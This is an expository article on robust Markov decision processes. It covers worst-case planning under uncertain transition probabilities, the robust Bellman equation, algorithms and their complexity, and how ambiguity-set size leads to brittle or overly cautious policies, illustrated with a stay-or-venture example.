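# Robust Markov decision processes: worst-case planning and when it becomes too cautious

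## Planning with uncertain transition probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It consists of the states a system can be in, the actions open to a planner, a reward for each move, and a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. MDPs go back to operations research in the late 1940s and 1950s, where a typical problem was how much stock to hold, and today they are also the theoretical basis of reinforcement learning. The standard theory assumes that the planner knows the transition model exactly, but Suilen, Badings and colleagues point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that planners almost never do in practice. In a robust MDP, the planner instead specifies a set of transition models that might be true and looks for the plan with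 the best worst-case performance across the set.

### States, rewards and value

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the planner wants the policy with the highest expected discounted total. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t, so at γ = 0.95 a reward 14 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) mention that 1 − γ can also be read as the probability, at each step, that the process stops and produces no further rewards.

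The expected discounted total is the return of the policy, and the value of a state is the return from starting there. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. The unknown v appears on both sides, so this is a system with one equation per state, and it has exactly one solution. A planner can find it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each pass reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Taking a maximising action in every state then gives an optimal policy, and no policy that remembers the past or randomises can do better.

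### Stay or venture

A small example shows what goes wrong when P is only an estimate. There are two states, home and a trap, where a trap is a state or group of states with low reward and no way out. At home the planner can stay, which gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, or venture, which gives a reward of 2 but leads to the trap with probability p. Every step in the trap gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.95.

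Staying forever is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Always venturing has a value V that satisfies V = 2 + 0.95(1 − p)V, so

$$V = \frac{2}{1 - 0.95\,(1-p)}$$

| Chance of falling, p | Always venturing is worth | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | venture |
| 1% | 33.6 | venture |
| 2% | 29.0 | venture |
| 5% | 20.5 | venture |
| 5.3% | 20 | tie |
| 10% | 13.8 | stay |
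| 20% | 8.3 | stay |

Venturing and staying home are equally good at exactly p = 1/19. In the Bellman equation, venturing once earns 1 extra now but risks, with probability p, losing a future at home worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, so it is better only if 19p is less than 1. Discounting can also be treated as a 5% chance at each step that the rewards end. Venturing doubles the reward per step, so it stops being worthwhile once the trap doubles that chance.

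The value drops fastest at the top of the table, falling by 6.4 as p rises from 0 to 1%, compared with about 0.3 as p rises from 19% to 20%. This is a problem because planners usually have the least data on the small probabilities of rare events.

### Why the optimal plan disappoints

Planners normally estimate transition probabilities by counting. If one of 100 recorded ventures ended in a fall, the estimate of p is 1%. Doing this for every state and action gives the nominal model, the single best estimate of the transition model. The obvious next step is to solve the Bellman equation as if the nominal model were true.

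Values computed from estimated transition probabilities are less reliable than the amount of data suggests, even when no policy is being optimised. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) used 164 million observations of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order catalogue firm. They sorted customers into 64 states, split the data into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each, and used each part separately to estimate the value of the firm's existing mailing policy. The full data gave an average value of 28.54 dollars. The 95% range of the 250 estimates ran from 26.59 to 30.49 dollars, a spread of roughly 14% of the average. The errors in the transition probabilities were tiny, but value depends on those probabilities through a matrix inverse, which can greatly amplify small errors, especially when γ is close to 1.

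The estimates in that exercise were at least about right on average, because the policy was fixed beforehand. If the planner uses the same estimates to choose the policy, the chosen policy's estimated value is too high on average, because maximisation favours actions whose values are overestimated. Mannor and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and two actions, both truly worth zero. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the planner reports the larger of the two, which is positive on average. The bias grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler, who named this the optimiser's curse in 2006, took three options worth zero, with estimates that err by a standard deviation of 1. They calculated that the option with the highest estimate looks better than it is by 0.85 on average, a result quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*.

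The same thing happens in stay or venture. Suppose the true p is 1/19, so that every policy is worth 20, and the planner has a record of 19 ventures. The record has a 36% chance of showing no falls, in which case the planner estimates p as zero, ventures, and expects 40. If the record shows one fall, the two policies tie, and if it shows more, the planner stays. It correctly expects 20 in both cases. Averaged over all possible records, the planner expects about 27 and gets 20. No record here makes the planner underestimate the policy it chooses, because bad luck in the data leads it to stay.

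So far the planner has overestimated its return but lost nothing by doing so. If p is 10%, however, a clean record of 19 ventures still occurs about one time in seven, and the planner who then expects 40 gets 13.8 after turning down a safe 20. Ou and Bi (2024) note in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that a skewed belief persists through the whole planning period, which makes the damage worse than in a one-off decision.

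Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked at 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies. All but two judged the policy with an estimated model of what would have happened under it. Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, and designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. This does not prove that the real schemes fail, and after an exchange with Bastani and colleagues, the researchers behind one of them produced estimates that avoid the flaw. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) stresses that optimisation can exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

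One remedy is to plan on half of the data and evaluate the plan on the other half. Mannor and colleagues proposed this for MDPs, and it removes the inflation as long as the errors in the two halves are independent. They warned that errors from a wrongly chosen functional form would appear in both halves. Bastani and colleagues constructed cases where such shared errors make the false gain arbitrarily large, whether or not the data are split. Even a perfect split corrects only the forecast, because the policy still comes from the flawed table. Mannor and colleagues had no solution for the flawed policy and doubted that a general one exists.

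### Chance and ignorance

A venture can turn out badly because of bad luck or because p is not actually 1%. Even if p is known to be 1%, a planner who always ventures is certain to fall eventually, after 100 steps on average. The figure of 33.6 already takes this risk into account.

Mannor and colleagues call the resulting spreads internal and parametric variance. The catalogue firm can ignore internal variance because the luck of individual customers averages out over a million of them. Parametric variance does not average out, because an error in the firm's probabilities applies to every customer. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, follows decision analysts in using "uncertainty" for chance with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for chance with unknown ones.

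An ordinary MDP built from estimated transition probabilities does not represent how much data supports them. One fall in 100 ventures and 100 falls in 10,000 both give an estimate of 1%, and so the same plan, but the smaller record is weaker evidence that the true p is below the threshold of 1/19. If the true p were 1/19, at most one fall in 100 ventures would still occur about 3% of the time, whereas at most 100 falls in 10,000 would practically never occur.

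### Planning for the worst model

A robust MDP gives it a place. Alongside the nominal model, the planner specifies an ambiguity set, the set of transition models to guard against. (Many papers say "uncertainty set".) Often this is everything within some distance of the nominal model, and the number that fixes the distance is the radius. Write $R(\pi, P)$ for the return of policy π under transition model P, and $\mathcal{U}$ for the ambiguity set. The robust problem is then

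$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; R(\pi, P)$$

The inner minimum is the policy's robust value, its expected return under the worst model in the set. The maximin rule is to choose the policy with the highest robust value. People often describe the problem as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an opponent called nature then picks the model that gives that policy the lowest expected return. Nature is a way of describing the minimum and doesn't require believing that the world is hostile.

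The maximin rule is appealing because, if the true model is in the set, the policy's true expected return cannot be lower than the robust value, which is its minimum expected return over the set. Within each model, the planner still takes a plain expectation over outcomes, so the rule does not make it risk-averse. If the set contains only the model with p = 1%, the maximin planner ventures and eventually falls into the trap, as an ordinary planner would.

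In stay or venture the ambiguity set is a range of values for p. Nature always picks the top of the range, since a higher p can only hurt a venturer, and nothing nature does affects a planner who stays. So staying has a robust value of 20 whatever the set, and venturing has the value in the table above at the highest p the set allows. Start from the estimate of 1%:

- With a radius of 4 percentage points the set reaches 5%. Venturing has a robust value of 20.5, and the planner ventures.
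- With a radius of 5 points the set reaches 6%. Venturing is down to 18.7, and the planner stays for good.

The decision depends entirely on whether the uncertainty set reaches 5.3%. The two cases have the same best estimate and similar robust values, but the planners behave completely differently. If p really is 1%, the second planner gives up 13.6 of the achievable return of 33.6, or 40%, to protect against a danger that isn't there. If p is 10%, the first planner gets 13.8, below the guaranteed 20.5, because the true p is outside its set and the guarantee doesn't apply.

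### Early history

The problem is nearly as old as the field. Silver (1963) addressed it in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Histories of robust MDPs usually start ten years later, with Satia and Lave (1973), *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. They gave algorithms for the maximin problem and for its optimistic counterpart, which assumes that the best model in the set is the true one. They also considered a Bayesian version, in which the planner holds a probability distribution over models and maximises the average value, and they used the pessimistic and optimistic policies to bound its value from below and above.

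The next papers described the set differently. In *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), White and Eldeib constrained the probabilities for each state and action with a finite list of linear inequalities, which they thought suitable for statistical confidence limits and even verbal statements of likelihood. In *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), Givan, Leach and Dean used a simpler special case, with only an upper and a lower bound on each transition probability and reward, which a computer can solve efficiently.

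Iyengar complained that earlier authors, including Satia and Lave and White and Eldeib, never discussed where the set of possible transition probabilities should come from, and that solving their robust problems took at least ten times as much computation as solving an ordinary MDP. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui added that intervals can represent statistical error very poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

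The modern form of the subject dates from two journal articles, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) and Iyengar (2005). Both built the ambiguity set from the data, as a statistical confidence region around the estimate, and solved the problem using a robust version of the Bellman equation that takes little more computation than the ordinary one. They had worked independently, and the overlap caused some friction. In his report, Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with priority on the computational results but objects that they had not shown that their equation gives the true robust value; their conference paper refers to a proof in a longer report. Iyengar's proof assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst probabilities for each state and action can be chosen independently of those for the others. He conceded at once that this condition is not always appropriate.

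## The robust Bellman equation and the game against nature

Solving the maximin problem directly means searching every policy and, for each policy, every model in the ambiguity set. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 policies, and each additional state doubles the number. Rectangularity makes this search unnecessary because it lets the planner find the worst case for one state and one action at a time.

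### Deriving the equation

The transition model is a table with one row of probabilities for each state and action. Under rectangularity, each state and action has its own set of allowed rows, $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$, and nature can choose any row from each set regardless of its other choices. The ambiguity set consists of all the tables nature can form this way.

Suppose the planner has committed to a policy π. Nature now has a sequential problem of its own. In each state it picks a row from those allowed for the action π(s), the system moves, and nature picks again, always trying to keep the planner's total reward low. This is an ordinary MDP in which rows take the place of actions and the rewards change sign. Grand-Clément calls it the adversarial MDP. The ordinary Bellman equation therefore applies, with a minimum where the planner would have a maximum:

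$$v^{\pi}(s) = \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_{s,\pi(s)}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,\pi(s),s') + \gamma\, v^{\pi}(s')\,\big]$$

The planner wants these values to be as high as possible and can choose the action in each state separately. That gives the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

In the minimum on the right, nature chooses the worst case for each row without regard to its choices in the other rows. If one unknown quantity, such as the weather, affected two rows, the two minima might require different weather, and no single model in the set would contain both worst-case rows. The solution of the equation could then be lower than the true robust value.

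In stay or venture, only the row for venturing from home is uncertain. If the set allows up to a 5% chance of falling, the equation for home is v = max(1 + 0.95v, 2 + 0.95 × 0.95v), and its solution is the 20.5 found earlier.

### Robust value iteration

The right-hand side of the equation turns one table of values into another. This mapping, the robust Bellman operator, is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together. For a fixed action and row, the operator averages the next states' values and multiplies by γ, so if two tables differ by at most d in any state, swapping one for the other changes the result by at most γd. Nature picks the smallest of many such results, and this minimum also changes by at most γd because none of the results changes by more. The same holds for the planner's maximum. Each application therefore shrinks the gap between the tables to at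 most γ times its previous size, so the equation has exactly one solution.

Grand-Clément points out that this proof does not use rectangularity. The operator has a unique fixed point for much more general uncertainty sets, but without rectangularity that fixed point need not be the robust value of anything.

Robust value iteration applies the operator again and again, as in an ordinary MDP:

1. Start with any values, for example 0 in every state.
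2. For each state and action, find the allowed row with the lowest expected sum of reward and discounted next value, using the current values. This step is the inner minimisation.
3. Give each state the highest result among its actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ). The values are then within ε of the solution.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result.

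With a 5% upper limit on the chance of falling, the value of home rises from 2 to 3.8 to 5.4 and eventually to 20.51. For ε = 0.01, the stopping rule ends the loop after 82 passes, about half of the 166 that Grand-Clément's general bound allows. The policy can be further from optimal than the values are, with a loss of up to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 0.38 here. That is small enough to rule out staying for good, which would lose 0.51.

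### One inner minimisation

Robust value iteration differs from ordinary value iteration only in step 2. Suppose an action leads to three possible states with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these states have values 10, 5 and 0. Ignoring rewards and discounting, the nominal expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.5.

Let the allowed rows be those within an L1 distance of 0.4 from the nominal row, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. Moving an amount m of probability from one state to another changes two entries by m each, which gives a distance of 2m, so nature can move at most 0.2. It does the most damage by moving this from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expectation by 10 per unit moved. The worst row is therefore (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the expectation falls from 6.5 to 4.5.

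Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, call the two states the donor and the receiver. They follow the worst row as the radius grows from zero:

| L1 radius | Probability moved | Worst row | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 1.5 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The expectation falls linearly in segments as the radius grows. Up to a radius of 1.0, nature moves probability from the best state to the worst. The best state then has no probability left, so nature takes it from the middle state instead, and the expectation falls half as steeply. Beyond 1.6, a larger radius changes nothing because nature already sends the planner to the worst state with probability 1.

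The best and worst states depend on the current values, so nature may choose a different row in the next pass of value iteration. The nominal probability of the worst state has almost no effect on how much probability nature moves there. If it had been zero, nature would still have moved 0.2.

### Who moves first

In most games it pays to move second. A player of rock-paper-scissors who sees the opponent's hand first wins every round. In the maximin problem nature moves second, since it picks the model after seeing the policy. If nature had to commit to a model first and the planner could see it, the planner would do at least as well:

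$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} R(\pi,P)\;\le\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\max_{\pi} R(\pi,P)$$

Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that for rectangular sets the two sides are equal, so the order of play doesn't matter. The result also covers games with a finite number of steps in which the planner and nature take turns.

Let v be the solution of the robust Bellman equation. For every state and action, including actions the planner will never take, pick the row of transition probabilities that attains the inner minimum at v. Rectangularity guarantees that these rows together form a model P* in the ambiguity set. At v, the ordinary Bellman equation for P* has the same right-hand side as the robust equation, so v solves both. No policy can earn more than v under P*, even if the planner knows P* in advance, and the robust policy earns at least v under every model in the set. This argument follows Grand-Clément,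 who explains that nature does not need to adapt to the policy when it can choose a separate row for every action.

The robust policy is therefore an ordinary optimal policy for a single worst-case model, P*. In stay or venture, a robust planner who estimates the chance of falling at 1%, with a radius of 5 percentage points, behaves exactly like an ordinary planner who is certain that the chance is 6%.

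The planner can use P* to check the ambiguity set. P* is a table of probabilities, so someone who knows the system can judge whether it is believable. If it isn't, the robust policy is optimal for probabilities that nobody expects, and the planner has a reason to shrink or reshape the set.

Finding P* requires v, though, and v already gives the robust policy, so P* is not a shortcut. It is also not the worst model for every policy. If a row leads to one of two towns, which town is worse may depend on what the policy does on arrival, so nature's best choice of row may also depend on the policy.

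### Fixed and time-varying nature

So far nature has picked one model and kept to it. Nilim and El Ghaoui also consider a nature that may pick a new row every time the system returns to a state. Iyengar calls the first version static and the second dynamic.

Data from one unchanging process give a confidence region for its transition probabilities, which makes the uncertainty set easier to justify in the fixed version. It is hard to say what a confidence region for constantly changing probabilities would be. However, the time-varying version is easier to compute, because a planner can solve it by working backwards from the last step, while the fixed version over a finite number of steps appears to be hard to solve. Nilim and El Ghaoui compromise by building the set as if the model were fixed, then planning against a nature that may change it. This errs on the side of caution, because nature's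 options include every fixed model in the set as well as the changing ones.

Over a short horizon, the difference between a fixed and a time-varying nature can be large. Suppose a courier has four days left and there is no discounting. A short trip takes one day and pays 1, a long trip takes three days and pays 2, and both pay on departure. The ambiguity set contains two models, one with only short trips and one with only long trips. Four short trips pay 4, and so do two long ones, because the second departs on day four. The courier therefore earns 4 against a fixed nature. A time-varying nature can reduce this to 3 by making the first trip long, which uses up three days, and the second short.

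This works only because there is a last day. With an infinite horizon and discounting, the future looks the same every time the system returns to a state, so the row that was worst last time is worst again and nature gains nothing by changing it. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that the two versions have the same robust value in this case. For a finite horizon with discounting, the gap shrinks by a factor of γ with every extra step. Suilen and colleagues report that the two versions can again have different values when the planner cannot observe the state directly, even if the set is rectangular.

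Grand-Clément's results show that a planner with memory cannot improve the robust value against a fixed nature by learning the true model along the way. If the true model is P*, there is nothing useful to learn, because the robust policy is already optimal for it. Learning may help a great deal under the other models in the set, but those gains do not raise the robust value.

### What robustness costs to compute

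Each pass of robust value iteration solves one inner minimisation for every state and action, so the price of robustness depends on how hard that small problem is. Nilim and El Ghaoui worked this out for sets based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{q(s')}$$

Suppose q is the nominal row and the set contains every row p whose divergence from q is at most some radius. Nature obtains the worst row by multiplying each nominal probability by exp(−v(s′)/λ) and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which gives more probability to states with low values. Only λ is unknown. A smaller λ moves the row further from q, so the planner can find λ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it. In the three-state example, a radius of 0.123 gives a λ of about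 8.2, a worst row of about (0.29, 0.32, 0.39) and the same expectation of 4.5.

Bisection needs few steps, so Nilim and El Ghaoui's algorithm takes longer than ordinary value iteration only by a factor proportional to log(1/ε) when computing an infinite-horizon solution to accuracy ε. Going from an accuracy of one in a thousand to one in a million doubles that factor. With a finite horizon of N steps, the factor is log(N/ε). They concluded that robustness requires practically no extra computation, which is fair for these sets, although the bound omits a constant factor.

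For interval sets, Suilen and colleagues describe a procedure that first gives every next state its lowest allowed probability. It then assigns the remaining probability starting with the worst state, filling each state to its upper limit before moving to the next. The L1 problem can also be solved by sorting the states by value. Both problems are linear programs, meaning they have a linear objective and linear constraints, so a general solver can handle them, but its running time can grow with the cube of the number of states. For L1 sets, Ho and colleagues' 2018 method updates each state in time proportional to SA log S, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. It was over 1,000 times faster than the commercial solver Gurobi on small problems, and the gap widened on larger ones. It also handles weighted L1 distances, where changes to some probabilities use up more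 of the radius than changes to others.

The 2018 paper also gives a similarly fast method for L1 sets under a weaker form of rectangularity. Under the same weaker form, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, added algorithms for sets based on the 2-norm and on a family of divergences that includes KL. These algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than those for ordinary MDPs.

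While value iteration only approaches the solution, robust policy iteration finds it exactly. Policy iteration computes the robust value of the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and stops when no switch helps. In the stay-or-venture example with a 6% upper limit, suppose the initial policy is to always venture, which has a robust value of 18.69. Staying for one step and then venturing as before is worth 1 + 0.95 × 18.69 = 18.76, so the planner switches to always staying. That policy has a robust value of 20, and the algorithm stops because venturing once and then staying would be worth only 19.86.

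Until 2026 it was unclear how long policy iteration could take in the worst case. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, settled the question for uncertainty sets that limit the largest change in any one probability. At a fixed discount factor the algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic operations grows only as a power of the problem's size, regardless of how many digits the probabilities have. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, proved a somewhat weaker bound, which does depend on the number of digits, for any rectangular set that linear inequalities can describe.

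Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, then proved strong bounds for weighted L1, general interval and Wasserstein sets (the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the states are). They also tightened Asadi and colleagues' bounds for plain L1 sets and for limits on the largest change. Zhong and Ye also found a linear program for robust MDPs that stays at a manageable size as long as the discount factor is fixed. An ordinary MDP can be written as a single linear program, but Iyengar had noticed that the obvious robust version isn't convex. Grand-Clément's linear program works, but its size grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhong and Ye instead wrote the successive steps of policy iteration into one linear program.

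In Zhong and Ye's proof, every block of T updates permanently rules out at least one bad action. T depends only on γ, so it is constant when γ is fixed, but it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. It is 72 for γ = 0.95 and 528 for γ = 0.99. Suilen and Pérez showed that an algorithm that stays polynomial when γ is part of the input would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open problem.

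## The size of the set: from brittle to paralysed policies

All of these algorithms take the ambiguity set as given, and how the resulting policy behaves depends largely on the set's size. A radius that is too small may produce a brittle policy, which does well under the nominal model but badly under models close to it. If the radius is too large, the policy may instead be paralysed, giving up nearly all the achievable return to avoid harms that occur only under models far from the nominal one.

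*Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, 2026) gives an example of brittleness from the cart-pole problem, where a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The planner divides the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation into intervals to get a finite number of states. With 15 intervals for each quantity, or 50,625 states, the optimal policy lasted 32.67 seconds per run. With 10 intervals each, the model looks much the same, but its optimal policy lasted only 2.45 seconds. A robust policy with the same modelling error lasted 15.77 seconds. When the error came from estimation instead, the ordinary policy lasted 4.68 seconds and the robust one 15.76. Robust planning recovered roughly 40% of the loss in both cases, so leaving the radius at zero can sacrifice performance.

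### Three meanings of "overconservative"

The word "overconservative" appears in most complaints about large sets, but it refers to different faults. Sometimes the guarantee is loose, with a robust value far below what the policy really earns. Sometimes the policy is poor, in that another would do much better under most plausible models, and sometimes it is paralysed.

A guarantee can be loose even when the policy is optimal. Suppose that in the stay-or-venture example, a flood can now send the planner from home to the trap. This happens with probability p at each step, whether the planner stays for a reward of 1 or ventures for a reward of 2, and the set allows any p up to 20%. The planner ventures, which is right for every p because the risk is the same and the reward is double. The robust value is 8.3. If p is really 1%, the planner earns 33.6, four times the guarantee, and no smaller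 set would have led to a better policy. The loose guarantee does harm only if someone uses it for another decision, such as whether to start the project.

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy overly conservative if its performance is mediocre under all possible parameters. The original stay-or-venture planner with a set from 0 to 6% comes close to this. Staying beats venturing only when p is above 5.3%, and then by at most 1.3, but it loses by 20 at p = 0. (A later section covers minimax regret, which compares these losses directly, as an alternative to the maximin rule.) A poor policy can also involve too much action rather than paralysis, as when a firm wastes money by repeatedly replacing healthy machines.

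To see paralysis, suppose that staying at home gives a reward of 0 and the trap gives −1 per step. The maximin planner now stays at home as soon as the set reaches 10.5%. If p is really 1%, the planner earns nothing, when venturing would have earned 30.4. But inactivity alone does not show that the set was too large. If p were 15%, venturing would have a negative expected return, and staying at home would be the best policy.

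### Small errors at every step

A radius that looks small for one transition can be very large for a whole plan. Suppose nature may replace a fraction e of every transition by a jump to a trap with zero reward, and that no reward is negative, so that nothing is worse than the trap. Nature will always use the whole fraction. The robust Bellman equation becomes

$$v(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\Big[(1-e)\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + e\cdot 0\Big]\Big\}$$

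where P is the nominal model. The last term is zero, which leaves an ordinary Bellman equation with the discount factor γ(1 − e) in place of γ. For a reward of 1 per step, the value falls as follows:

| Fraction e | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

An error of 1% per step hardly affects the value for a planner who looks about ten steps ahead, but it halves the value for one who looks 100 steps ahead. The value halves when the error e equals (1 − γ)/γ, which is close to one divided by the planner's horizon. For γ = 0.95 this is 1/19, the threshold in stay or venture. At e = 10% the effective horizon is at most ten steps whatever the discount factor, so a very patient planner and a moderately patient one get almost the same robust value.

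If there is only one sensible policy, this just loosens the guarantee. Otherwise, it makes the planner favour earlier rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 2 in 40 steps' time is worth 1.34 now, so the planner prefers it to an immediate reward of 1. With e = 1%, it is worth 0.90, and the planner takes the immediate reward. This kind of overconservatism looks like short-sightedness, so an observer might not connect it with caution.

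The calculation assumes that nature can send the agent to the trap from every state. If the data contain no such jump, whether nature can add one depends on how the planner measures distance between models. Nature's ability to do this in every state at once depends on whether the uncertainty set is rectangular. Later sections cover both conditions.

### Abrupt switches

As the radius grows, the robust value changes smoothly, but the policy does not. The table follows stay or venture, with its original rewards and an estimate of 1% for p:

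| Radius (percentage points) | Highest p in the set | Policy | Robust value | Return if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | venture | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 1 | 2% | venture | 29.0 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 3% | venture | 25.5 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 5% | venture | 20.5 | 33.6 |
| 5 | 6% | stay | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 21% | stay | 20 | 20 |

Increasing the radius up to 4.26 points only lowers the guarantee. Above 4.26 points, the planner stays, and further increases have no effect. The robust value does not indicate beforehand that this switch is near.

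Each policy's robust value falls continuously as the set grows, except that the value of staying is constant. The planner picks the policy with the highest robust value, so it switches where two value curves cross. Randomising does not make the switch gradual, because a mixed policy can still be worse than staying. With a 6% limit, venturing half the time has a robust value of 19.1, compared with 18.7 for always venturing and 20 for always staying. A problem with thousands of states may have many such crossings, each affecting a few states, and the average return can then look like a smooth function of the radius.

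Sets based on the KL divergence have another threshold. A row that puts all the probability on an outcome with nominal probability q has divergence log(1/q) from the nominal row. Once the radius reaches this value for the smallest nonzero probability in the model, nature can make any outcome with nonzero nominal probability certain. How likely the possible outcomes are then makes no difference. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) describes the result as a worst-path problem. The threshold is 4.6 for a 1% chance of falling and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million chance, which is only three times as large. The planner in stay or venture gives up at a much smaller KL radius, 0.046.

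Some early learning algorithms worked at this extreme. Heger's Q̂-learning (1994) keeps an estimated value for each action and lowers it whenever an outcome is worse than the estimate, but never raises it, so a single bad outcome lowers the estimate permanently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example of Heger's where this caution is attractive. One policy earns 311 on average but may earn as little as 44, and the other always earns 310 (both also earn the same small later reward). The worst-case rule chooses the second policy, giving up 1 on average to avoid the risk of earning only 44.

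Q̂-learning did less well when Gaskett (2003) tried it in a grid world with a cliff and random outcomes. According to García and Fernández, the algorithm was extremely pessimistic, which can do more harm than good, and it never reached the goal. Gaskett proposed a compromise that values the next state as a weighted average of its best and worst actions. With equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as before, although it sometimes reached the goal. The weights apply again at every step, so after ten steps the assumption that the agent will choose well throughout has a weight of about one in a thousand.

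### Experiments with more and less caution

Xu and Mannor wanted to show planners the range of options between ignoring the worst case and planning only for it. They kept the ambiguity set fixed and varied the weight on its worst case relative to the nominal model. In their example, a firm decides at each stage whether to replace a machine or keep running it. The transition probabilities are known, but the running costs are uncertain, and more uncertain for older machines.

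A firm that plans only for the nominal costs expects to pay 16.79 under the nominal model and 29.28 in the worst case. Planning only for the worst case cuts the worst-case figure by 12%, to 25.68, but raises the nominal one by 12%, to 18.76. Xu and Mannor then drew costs at random 300 times from the allowed intervals. Policies chosen mainly for the nominal costs did well on average, but did worse than the more robust ones when the measure penalised large deviations heavily. The test favoured the nominal policies because the nominal costs were the exact averages of the random ones.

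A weighted criterion is harder to use when the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the best action may then depend on how the planner reached the current state. Xu and Mannor construct an example with equal weights on the nominal and worst-case rewards, in which one state offers two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 5. The risky action gives 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case, an average of 6, so a planner certain to reach this state should choose it. But the planner may also arrive by a route that nominally leads elsewhere, to a reward of 10. On that route, it reaches this state only in the worst case, so its choice affects only the worst-case reward, and the safe action is better by 5 to 4. The planner therefore has to remember its route, and Xu and Mannor conclude that the general problem is intractable.

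More recent experiments vary the radius and test the policies under conditions that differ from the planning model. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) includes a test on a modified gambler's problem, in which a gambler bets on a series of coin flips. The planner assumed a 60% chance of winning each flip and guarded against a Wasserstein ball with a radius between 0.1 and 0.9. The experimenters then set the true chance between 20% and 80%. Larger radii helped when the true chance was 60% or lower and could reduce the return when it was higher. A radius of 0.5 looked like a reasonable compromise, though it would be hard to justify for a gambler who is confident in the 60% estimate.

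Calling such a policy "conservative" can be misleading, because a planner who guards against a bad coin may place larger bets. In the classical version of the game, where the gambler wants to reach a target sum, small bets are best if the coin is favourable, but large bets are best if it is unfavourable, because a long series of small bets makes an overall loss more likely.

In two experiments in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to learn policies, most of the benefit came at small or moderate radii. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) compares training radii in a coordination task for several agents after a large shift in the transition probabilities. The average return was 0.037 with a radius of zero, 0.214 with 0.1 and 0.254 with 0.2, and larger radii added little. Robust training also lowered performance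 when nothing had shifted. Each setting had only three training runs, so the evidence for the increase between radii of zero and 0.1 is much stronger than the evidence for the later differences.

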